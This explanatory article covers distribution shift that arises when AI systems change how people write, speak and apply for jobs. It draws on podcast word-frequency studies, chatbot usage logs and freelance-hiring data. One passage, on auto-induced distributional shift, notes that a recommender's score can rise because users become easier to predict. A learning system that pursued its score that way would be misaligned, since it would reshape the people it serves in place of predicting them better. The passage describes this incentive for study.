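# Distribution shift when earlier AI systems have changed the people who produce training data

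## What does it mean for AI to have changed the people behind the data?

Machine learning models learn from records of what people wrote, chose and decided, and they tend to work best when the people they serve resemble the people in those records. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A recession, a new law or a change of season can cause it, and now AI systems can too. People write and program with chatbots, pick up some of their patterns, and act on the predictions of other models. Records from before these systems may therefore misrepresent the people a new model serves, while newer records reflect both the people and the older models that influenced them.

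Suppose an employer gathered several thousand job applications in 2021 and recorded whether each recruit was doing well a year after being hired. It trained a model to predict that outcome from the application letter, and it still uses the same model to sort applications in 2026. The employer learns the outcome only for people it hires, which is a separate problem, so this example assumes that the hires were a fair sample of the applicants. The 2021 letters are pre-AI data, meaning data from before the relevant AI system was in use. For general text, the usual dividing line is the release of ChatGPT, which Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* dates to 30 November 2022. Applicants in 2021 had spelling checkers, but hardly any had a program that would write the letter for them.

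Let x stand for what the model receives, here the letter, and y for the outcome, here whether the applicant does well in the job. The training distribution, P(x, y), gives the frequency of every combination of letter and outcome in the population behind the training records. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each kind of letter is. P(y|x) is the share of people who do well among those who send a letter of kind x, which is what the employer's model is meant to estimate. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one in the data the model is later used on, so a change in either factor can produce it.

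### New inputs, or a new rule

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) attributes the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the example, the employer might start advertising in a second city, where more people hold vocational diplomas, so that such applicants go from 10% of the pool to 40%. A letter of any given kind is still as good a sign as before, but the model receives some kinds more often than it did in training.

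The standard repair is importance reweighting, in which each old example counts during training in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. The weight in Liu and colleagues is the probability of the example in the new data divided by its probability in the old. When P(y|x) is the same in both, that factor cancels, and the weight is

w(x) = P₂₀₂₆(x) / P₂₀₂₁(x)

Each 2021 application from someone with a vocational diploma now counts four times (0.40 / 0.10), and each of the others counts two thirds (0.60 / 0.90). The employer can calculate these weights from the new letters alone, without waiting a year to see how anyone turns out. The method can't account for a kind of letter that never occurred in 2021, because there are no old examples of it to weight up. Covariate shift can also cause harm by itself. It would not hurt a model with the best possible estimate for every x, but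 *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that a model without such estimates can do worse after the change, since its errors may be on the kinds of input that have become common.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between input and outcome. It is worse because the old rule becomes wrong. In 2021, a letter that addressed the employer's own products and problems took an evening to write, and people who would do well in the job were more willing or able to spend that time. In 2026, a chatbot can produce such a letter in a minute. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

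| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 50% | 50% |
| Of these, share who send a tailored letter | 70% | 95% |
| Of the other applicants, share who send one | 30% | 90% |
| Tailored letters among all letters | 50% | 92.5% |
| Senders of a tailored letter who would do well | 70% | 51% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which for 2026 gives (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51. The applicants are as good as before, but the model still assigns a 70% chance of success to anyone with a tailored letter. Because nearly everyone now sends one, its average forecast for the pool is 67%, while the true rate is 50%.

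Reweighting does not help here. P(x) has changed too, so the employer could follow the formula and give each tailored letter from 2021 a weight of 1.85. But those letters still have their 2021 outcomes, so the model would learn the outdated 70% with more weight behind it. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. The employer needs new outcomes as well as new letters to learn what a tailored letter now indicates, and the outcomes take a year to arrive.

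Concept shift is older than chatbots. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), on the neighbouring problem of screening loan applicants, gives a sudden turn in the economy or a new lending policy as common causes. And whether a given change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on what the employer records. Let a stand for whether a chatbot helped with the letter. Then

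P(y|x) = Σₐ P(y|x, a) · P(a|x)

If every application came with an honest note of a, the employer might find that tailored letters written without help are still associated with a 70% success rate, and that mainly the share of letters written with help has changed. Part of the concept shift would then become covariate shift, which is easier to repair. Without the note, the employer can see only that the rule has stopped working.

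### Four routes into the archive

AI can alter the employer's archive in four ways, and a remedy for one of them can be useless or harmful for another.

Some applicants in 2026 paste the job advertisement into a chatbot and send whatever it writes. Such a letter is machine-written text, meaning text that a model produced and a person did not substantially rework. It contains little information about the applicant, so an employer that can identify these letters loses little by leaving them out of the training data. Developers of language models have another reason to filter out machine-written text, because repeated training on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, in which a model loses rare content and quality.

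Another applicant writes an account of her career, asks the chatbot to shorten and reorder it, rejects half of the suggestions and adds a paragraph about why she left her last job. Her letter is AI-assisted work, a term that covers writing, code or decisions that a person produced while using an AI system. Deleting it would discard her facts and judgement along with the chatbot's edits. Deleting all such letters would leave only those from people who avoid chatbots, who may differ from other applicants in age, trade and many other ways. If most applicants in 2027 have help with their letters, a training set without assisted letters represents a kind of applicant who is becoming rare. The employer needs to relearn what an assisted letter indicates, and it helps to know which applicants used which tools.

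AI-influenced people are people whose unaided speech, skill or choices have changed through contact with AI systems. For example, an applicant who has read chatbot prose every day for three years might use its common words and paragraph structure even when he writes a letter by hand, without a computer. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not remove this influence, because he wrote the letter himself. A filter based on style might even discard his letter and keep a plainer one written by a chatbot.

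The influence can also change the labels, y. A manager who reads assisted reports all day may start to rate unassisted ones more harshly, which changes what the label "doing well" means even though the recruits' work is the same as before. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a related example from news recommendation, where exposure to a fabricated story makes people judge it more accurate afterwards and presumably makes them more interested in such stories. Cleaning the archive can't correct for changes like these. A developer has to collect new data to model people as they are now, and turn to old records or to people with little exposure to learn how they were before.

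The remaining route is composition change, in which the mix of people contributing data changes but no individual behaves differently. Imagine that machine translation takes much of translators' work and a number of them apply for the employer's office jobs. Each writes the letter she would have written in 2021, but the archive fills with letters from a kind of applicant that was rare in it before. People can also drop out of the data. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. The outlet's recommendation system may then appear to perform better because the moderate readers have left.

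Reweighting is designed for composition change, but it requires the archive to record what distinguishes the groups. Otherwise, the new mixture of people shows up as a change in P(y|x), and the employer will mistake it for concept shift. If a group has left altogether, someone has to recruit its members again. Simply collecting more human data is a poor substitute, at least in the simulations in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), where a model trains on its own output over many rounds while fresh human data enters the mix. Data from users with the most common preferences mostly duplicated what the model already generated, whereas a small amount from the most unusual users did more to preserve variety. Real users may be less tidy than this mathematical model of them, but the result suggests that advice to add more human data should specify which people it should come from.

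### A developer's own influence and everyone else's

The employer's own model may change the applications it later receives. If applicants learn that letters about teamwork do well, they will write about teamwork. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this kind of change, which an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They contrast it with the distribution shift that occurs when a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, which the system did not cause. The employer likewise did not cause the changes that ChatGPT has made to application letters, but OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, partly did, and it may later receive those letters as training data.

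The worry behind the term is about what a learning system gets rewarded for. If a developer scores a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions improve or because the users have become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues did not think all such shift was bad. A collision alarm that works, for example, makes its own forecasts false by helping drivers avoid crashes. Also in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues founded the theory of performative prediction, which treats the data as a function of the deployed model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this theory.

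Influence between separate systems is harder to notice. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on maintaining such systems, lists "hidden feedback loops" among the risks. In a hidden loop, two systems that exchange no data affect each other through the world. For example, a bug in one investment firm's trading model can move prices and so change what another firm's model buys.

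Google Flu Trends is an example of a system whose data was spoiled by another system. It used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) attributes part of the error to careless statistics and part to changes in the search engine. Google began suggesting additional search terms in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could prompt flu searches that people would not otherwise have made, so the same number of searches would indicate less flu. Engineers elsewhere in the company, not the flu model, had changed how people searched. The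 evidence that these changes contributed to the error is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, but Google never published the model's 45 search terms, and outsiders could not rerun it.

This distinction determines what a developer can try. Our employer can leave its own model out of use in a few offices and compare the applications and hires there with the rest. Those offices would be a holdout group, meaning people or cases that a developer deliberately keeps from a model's influence to observe outcomes without it. The employer can't withhold ChatGPT from applicants in the same way, so their letters would keep changing even if it froze its own model for five years.

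For most developers, the outside influence is probably now the larger of the two. Pew Research Center survey data, as reported by Search Engine Journal, showed that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT as of May 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. This is OpenAI's own count, and it measures exposure, not how many of those people write, speak or decide differently as a result.

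In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) define the newer term in their title as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Users' choices become training data, the resulting model shapes their later choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. They grant that the press, radio and television changed people too, but argue that AI-based recommenders have magnified the pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity of the process.

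It is difficult to check from outside how far that is true. Pedreschi and colleagues say that only a handful of studies had examined the feedback loop itself, rather than just the one-way effect of recommendations on users. Their data typically showed what users chose but not what a system had recommended to them beforehand, and nobody outside the platforms knew how often the models were retrained. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore call for records of each round of the loop, including the recommendation, the user's reaction and the subsequent retraining.

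## How far have people's speech and use of chatbots changed?

Writing is weak evidence that AI has influenced how people use language. A job applicant who writes "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT overused, may have picked it up from reading chatbot prose or pasted it from a chatbot. Speech is better evidence, because nobody can paste a sentence into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts and academic talks for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, and they have since extended the work to recordings from April 2026.

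They first had to establish which words those were. They took scientific abstracts, asked three OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase them, and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. Each word's "GPT score" is the difference in log-odds:

score = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

Here p is the share of abstracts that contain the word. "Delve" scored above 4, so its odds of appearing in an edited abstract were more than 50 times its odds of appearing in an original. "Boast", "meticulous" and "groundbreaking" also scored high.

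### A stand-in for speech without ChatGPT

Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so a rise in "delve" after November 2022 would not by itself show that ChatGPT was responsible. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT, using synthetic control, a method that economists apply to policies. To judge the effect of a law in one state, an economist combines other states, in fixed proportions, into a stand-in whose outcomes closely matched the real state's before the law. The gap between the two after the law is the estimated effect. In the speech study, "delve" takes the place of the state with the new law, and other words serve as the other states.

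Let yⱼ,ₜ be the logarithm of the share of podcast episodes in month t that contain a "donor" word j. The stand-in for "delve" is

ŷₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ · yⱼ,ₜ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

An optimiser chooses the weights wⱼ so that the stand-in ŷ tracks "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and the same weights are then used to extend ŷ past the release. Five words hold 82% of the weight: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". They are unrelated to "delve" because Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since a near-synonym such as "explore" might become less common as "delve" becomes more common. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or avoids. This left words with a similar history to "delve" and no obvious reason to change in frequency because of the release.

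To check whether the gap was just noise, they repeated the procedure for each of 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None differed from its stand-in as much after the release, relative to the difference before it, as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

The gap between "delve" and its stand-in varied by type of podcast, and it later changed direction:

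| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | −38% |

The early rises are statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in science and technology and in business. The only significant later figure is the fall in the sample across categories, which barely meets that threshold. So there is good evidence that people in some fields took up the word, but little that English speakers in general did.

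The decline has two plausible causes. OpenAI's newer models use "delve" less. In edited abstracts, its odds relative to the human originals fell from about 380 to 1 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 40 to 1 with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 uses the word less than people do. The word also became notorious as a sign of chatbot prose, and some speakers may now avoid it. Such avoidance would also be an influence of chatbots on speech, and it is a problem for developers because a model fitted to speech from early 2024 would learn that "delve" was on the rise, just before its use fell below the level expected without ChatGPT.

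"Delve" is the extreme case, but Yakura and colleagues also examined the 36 words with the highest scores, the top 1% of the 3,535 they tested. Relative to their stand-ins, 28 rose and 8 fell, and 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were clear enough to rule out no change. On average, growth in the use of these words sped up by about 7% a year (a slope of 0.030 on a base-10 log scale), compared with about 1% for the whole vocabulary. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up after "delve" had dropped back. The words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

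Yakura and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT had merely copied words that were already coming into fashion. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and the average change in slope for the 36 words stayed near zero, which makes a pre-existing trend less likely to explain the result. They can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the donor words, in which case the stand-in would not accurately represent speech without ChatGPT.

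### Which speech is unscripted?

Yakura and colleagues found the same rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, again with a p-value of 0.01. But a lecturer may read from notes she wrote with ChatGPT, which would make the talk AI-assisted work and show little about her own vocabulary. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared abstracts and talks by the same group of people at machine learning conferences and found a smaller effect in the talks. They point out that speakers usually don't use a language model while presenting, though a speaker may well have used one to prepare the talk.

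This is why the podcasts matter more. Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million candidate episodes and kept those with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch. To filter out scripted episodes, they trained a classifier on human ratings of how scripted an episode sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions, corrections and filler words. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

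The classifier is about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes must remain in the sample. Suppose that one in ten of the remaining episodes was scripted, and that "delve" was initially equally common in scripted and unscripted episodes. For scripts to account for the whole 44% rise, the word would have had to become more than five times as common in them. That is possible, given how strongly GPT-3.5 favoured the word, but a large share of podcasters would have had to start reading out ChatGPT's sentences. Leftover scripts probably inflate the estimate somewhat but are unlikely to explain all of it.

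Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a smaller and more hand-picked sample of 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology. They listened to an episode of each to check that people were speaking freely, and collected 22 million words. Half came from before 2022, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and half from 2023 to 2025. Each show contributed the same number of episodes to both periods. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the sample, of which 14 became more common and six less common. The average rise was moderate but statistically significant, while 87 synonyms used as a baseline split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

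The results for individual words were less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm", another supposed chatbot favourite, fell by 18%. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because podcasters now talk about aligning AI with human values. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million words. This is close to the 44% in the larger study, but each period had only a few dozen occurrences, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Even after the rise, a listener would hear "delve" only about once in every 230,000 words.

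The two studies disagree about some words. Yakura and colleagues found that "crucial" and "groundbreaking" were among the words with the clearest rises, but Anderson and colleagues found that "crucial" fell by 25% and "groundbreaking" by 41%, although the fall in "groundbreaking" was not significant. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Yakura and colleagues' larger study compared each word's frequency with its expected frequency over the first 18 months, so a word could count as rising if it fell more slowly than expected. Anderson and colleagues compared raw frequencies and included data from 2025, by which time some early rises had reversed. A list of "AI words" therefore doesn't reliably predict how the use of any single word will change in speech.

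Anderson and colleagues have no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and they note that many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022. Language models may have amplified an existing change. They also point out that speech has changed far less than scientific writing, which suggests that much of the change in writing comes from people using the tools rather than from changes in the people themselves.

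Neither study followed the same speakers over time, so the results could reflect a change in who was speaking. The larger corpus covers 38,294 shows, half of which contributed no more than five episodes. If people who already liked ChatGPT's kind of vocabulary took up podcasting in 2023, its use could rise even if nobody changed how they spoke. The timing of the rise makes this less likely, and the rise remained after the ten shows that used "delve" most were removed. Anderson and colleagues partly solved the problem by pairing episodes from the same shows, but the guests still differ. The podcast evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that people changed how they speak.

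### Picking up a word in one conversation

An experiment that Yakura and colleagues ran in April 2026 showed that chatbots can change a person's word choice. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Without telling the players, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", chosen at random for each player. After each of the 12 rounds, the player described the target picture aloud.

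The players then did three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures, without the chatbot, for an imagined future player. They used a given word 58% of the time if their chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the synonym. When they later chose directly between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time (chance would be 50%). Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

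Because of the random assignment, neither fashion nor composition can explain the difference. The participants changed their word choices, most without realising it, but the change was small. The synonyms were equally ordinary, the puzzles took only three minutes, and people adapt to human conversation partners to a comparable degree. The experiment establishes a mechanism that could produce the pattern in the podcasts. It does not show whether the effect lasts for weeks or extends from choosing between "mug" and "cup" to opinions and judgements.

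A transcript of a 2024 conversation between people may show a slight influence from GPT-3.5 on how they speak, and a filter for machine-written text would not remove that influence.

### Changed users or new users?

People can also change how they use chatbots, and the records of this use track individuals over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. The researchers excluded anyone who had appeared in the data between January and March, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. Separately, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to represent overall usage.

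Usage as a whole changed a good deal in six months:

| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed little between the first and last quarters of their own histories, which suggests that they were not learning to do much more with the chatbot. The complexity of their messages, measured by average sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times larger, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. Sometimes individuals and the population changed in opposite directions. The average number of user messages per conversation rose by about half in the population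 sample but fell over time among moderately active individuals.

Most of the change in how people used Copilot came from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used it on only one to four days, too few to learn much, and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later already differed from earlier starters in the same direction as the overall population was changing. Heavy users also differed from other users from their earliest conversations.

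New users can raise the share of conversations that ask for generated text even if nobody's behavior changes. Suppose that April's users ask for it in 6% of their conversations and newcomers do so in 17%. Once newcomers account for half of all conversations, the overall share is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 17% = 11.5%, which is nearly double the original share, as happened on Copilot. The sampling may also have changed the mix of users. Because it excluded everyone from before April, frequent users could build up in the sample over the months and tilt later conversations towards their habits.

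The number of different purposes and subjects in individual users' Copilot chats fell by about 10 to 30% over their histories, which suggests that they tried several things and then kept to the ones that worked. The most active users also began asking for generated text more often, as did users overall. Averages can hide individual changes that cancel out, for example if one user starts programming with the chatbot while another stops.

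The shifts in the table are therefore mainly composition change from Microsoft's point of view, but the newcomers may have changed before they arrived. Someone who first opened Copilot in September 2024 may have spent a year with ChatGPT, and whatever she learned there would look like a fixed trait in Microsoft's logs. The falling shares for facts and websites also don't establish that people had changed how they search, because they could have been typing the same queries into Bing's ordinary search box or into Google.

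Whether a model's users are new or have changed matters to a developer who wants to keep the model suited to them. Reweighting old conversations can account for new users if the logs identify people like them. But if individuals had changed, their old conversations would misrepresent them, and no weighting by user would correct that.

### The trouble with WildChat

Few researchers have access to chatbot companies' logs. Many rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their data. They used the models through Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, so the collection over-represents people already familiar with such sites. Developers have also used WildChat to fine-tune models and build benchmarks, so its peculiarities can carry over into both.

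Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found a very different population. Even among WildChat's lightest users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for light users of Copilot. Travel and shopping were rarer. To compare the whole mix of purposes, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.34 between WildChat and Copilot's light users, and 0.26 between WildChat and Copilot's heavy users. WildChat therefore most resembles the heaviest users of an ordinary chatbot, though not very closely.

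Much of WildChat evidently comes from programs connected to the free service rather than from people conversing. The full public collection holds about 3.2 million conversations, and 39% of them begin with a long block of text shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common of these templates, a prompt for the model to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat, accounts for about 200,000 conversations. Most of the largest templates appear in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson limited their main comparison to earlier data.

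WildChat also identifies users only roughly, by scrambled IP addresses, so one person with a laptop and a phone may count as two users, and a household or office may count as one. This may blur differences between users and hide changes in individual users.

These problems affect any claim based on WildChat that people's ideas or requests became less varied after a model update. A single automated template that starts running in the same month could reduce the measured variety even if no person had changed. Accepting such a claim would require evidence that the result holds after templates are removed, and for the same people before and after the update. Ideally, the result would also appear in another company's logs, since even the direction of a trend can differ between sources. Information gathering rose on Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of conversations on WildChat.

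### Settling into a way of asking

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used WildChat to study how people phrase their requests. They analyzed only the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users from April 2023 to May 2024, before the worst of the automated bursts. They separated what the user wanted from the wording around it. In "Please write a story about a fox", the request is for a story about a fox, and "please" is part of the wording.

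They then counted how many distinct kinds of request and of wording each of 2,032 long-term users had tried by their i-th conversation. The averages fit two simple curves:

requests ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

wordings ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

By the twentieth conversation, the typical user had made about 14 kinds of request but had used only three or four kinds of wording, most of them from the first few conversations. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's conversations, the tendency for successive wordings to become more alike largely disappeared. The pattern therefore depends on the order of the conversations, not merely on having more of them to compare.

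In this log, each user's wording grew more consistent, but the distance between different users' wordings stayed about the same. That distance should have shrunk if chatbots were leading everyone to a single way of asking.

People tended to reuse words from their first five conversations. Those who had written "please" then used it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for the rest. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the effect of early experience, and they fitted a statistical model that gives each user a separate baseline tendency. The model can't show whether early experience is the cause, because a polite person will say "please" both early and late, and their first five conversations already reflect that politeness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs do not support causal claims.

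Templates in WildChat are a problem here too. A user who writes a few requests by hand and then pastes the same template every day will appear to have settled into a habit, but not one that is useful for studying language. One of the largest templates, which asks for image prompts, was already in use before the September 2024 cutoff. The finding that people settle into habits quickly fits the narrowing on Copilot, but the figure of three to five conversations comes from an unusual group and may not hold elsewhere.

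Users' habits of wording can also loosen. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 once WildChat offered it. Their last few prompts to GPT-3.5 were worded almost identically, but the wording of their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. These people chose to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task, so the new model may not have caused the change. If it did, releasing a model trained on users' settled habits may unsettle those habits.

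## Why do old predictors fail when people write with AI?

In the hiring example, tailored letters lost most of their value once a chatbot could write them in a minute. Their earlier value came from signalling, a mechanism the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. It works if a letter takes weak applicants more effort than strong ones. Suppose that a tailored letter takes a strong applicant 30 minutes and a weak one three hours, because the weak applicant has to work out what the job involves, and that any applicant would spend up to an hour to improve their chance of being hired. Only strong applicants will then write one, and an employer can infer ability from the letter even if the job involves no letter-writing. A model trained on the old letters has learned that tailoring goes with ability, but its training data don't include the difference in effort that linked them.

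### The price of a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, a site where people around the world compete for short jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. An application consists of a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which the site's click records showed for most workers.

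They had a language model grade each proposal on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, grammar and tone. The result is a score from 0 to 18, here called the tailoring score. A proposal got no points for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker.

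Galdin and Silbert considered a simpler approach, training a model on the proposals that had won jobs before ChatGPT and using it to score all the others. They rejected it because the model would have learned features that depended on how the market worked at the time. Ordinary hiring models are built this way, and the study's results suggest that they would become less accurate once applicants write with AI.

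Before ChatGPT, a proposal with a tailoring score one standard deviation higher had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower, when the average bid was about $149. The score also reflected effort, rising by about 0.4 points on average when the same worker spent twice as long on a proposal. Among hired workers, each additional point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Most of the later figures below come from March to July 2024, when the site had offered its own AI writing tool for about a year.

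| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in chance of a five-star job, per point of tailoring | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in that chance when time spent doubles, other things equal | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

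The last two rows show that workers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to do the job well, by almost the same margin as before, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, more time was even associated with a slightly lower tailoring score. The click records would still have been a useful predictor, but employers see only the text.

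AI might also have changed the jobs themselves. If chatbots now help weak programmers finish their work, ability would matter less to the outcome, and no signal of ability would predict it well. That can't be the whole explanation, because a worker's reputation on the site still predicted five-star jobs, only somewhat less strongly than before. The share of applications from people who had never been hired there also rose from 13% to 21%, but adjusting for reputation, price, country and time of arrival leaves the result much the same. Although the later estimate rests on only 1,659 hired workers, its margin of error is about half a percentage point per point of tailoring, so a relation as strong as the old one is very unlikely.

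Employers seem to have adjusted too slowly. In 2024 they still valued an extra standard deviation of tailoring at about $15, or $11 once Galdin and Silbert accounted for use of the site's tool, although tailoring no longer predicted a good result. They may like tailored proposals for other reasons. But if they were following an outdated rule, a model trained on their recent hiring decisions would learn it too.

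### An estimate and a simulation

Galdin and Silbert also estimated that the correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55 before ChatGPT. They inferred ability from workers' prices and effort, using an economic model in which able workers find effort easier, so the estimate depends on that model being accurate. They did not estimate a correlation for the later period, because their method requires a working market in signals and they thought this market had broken down.

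They then simulated the earlier market without written signals, so that employers could judge applicants only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than they did with signals, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs and so couldn't compete on price, and partly because visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The real market of 2024 had not gone that far, since employers still gave proposals some weight.

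### How wrong does the old rule become?

The 0.55 can be used to illustrate how much damage an outdated rule does. Let A be ability and S the signal, both standardised, meaning that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from the old data is

predicted A = 0.55 · S

If the true correlation is now ρ, the mean squared error of this rule is

E[(A − 0.55 · S)²] = 1 − 2 · 0.55 · ρ + 0.55² = 1.30 − 1.10 · ρ

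With the old correlation of 0.55, the old rule's error is 0.70. If the correlation falls to zero, the error rises to 1.30, which is worse than the 1.00 an employer would get by ignoring the letters and predicting average ability for everyone. The two methods have equal error when the correlation is 0.275, half its original value. For any rule of this form, once the correlation has dropped by more than half, it is better to ignore the signal than to keep using the old rule.

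That calculation understates the old rule's error because it standardises the signal afresh in each period, whereas a deployed model would keep the 2021 scale. On Freelancer.com, the average tailoring score rose by 0.79 of its old standard deviation, and the spread of scores grew by 56%. If ability itself stayed the same and its correlation with the signal fell to zero, the rule would overrate the average applicant by 0.43 standard deviations, and its error would be 1.93. The employer could reduce that error without knowing any outcomes by rescaling the new letters' scores to the old average and spread, but the error would still be at least 1.30.

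The harm also depends on how the employer uses the predictions. If it only ranks applicants and interviews the top ten, a signal with zero correlation makes the ranking random, which is no worse than choosing without letters. The ranking does worse than random only if the correlation turns negative.

### When employers change their minds

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it introduced the AI writing tool. They had 5 million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, and could tell from the site's records which ones workers had written with the tool, though employers could not. They measured tailoring by how much the letter's keywords overlapped with the job post's. This method is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's but does not rely on a language model.

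Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were least tailored gained the most, and the best writers' gains were 27% smaller, so letters from good and bad writers became more alike. Only 17% of letters in the sample came from the tool, though other workers may have used ChatGPT or GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Even so, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts the applicant, fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Because both correlations fell by more than half, the calculation above implies that a simple linear rule fitted to the earlier letters would have predicted callbacks slightly better by ignoring tailoring, and offers better by a larger margin.

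These figures measure employers' decisions, whereas a five-star rating is given after the work is done. A model trained to predict whom employers will choose can fail because employers have changed how they choose, even if applicants' letters are as closely related to their ability as before. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and workers' review scores rose by 5%. This may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews.

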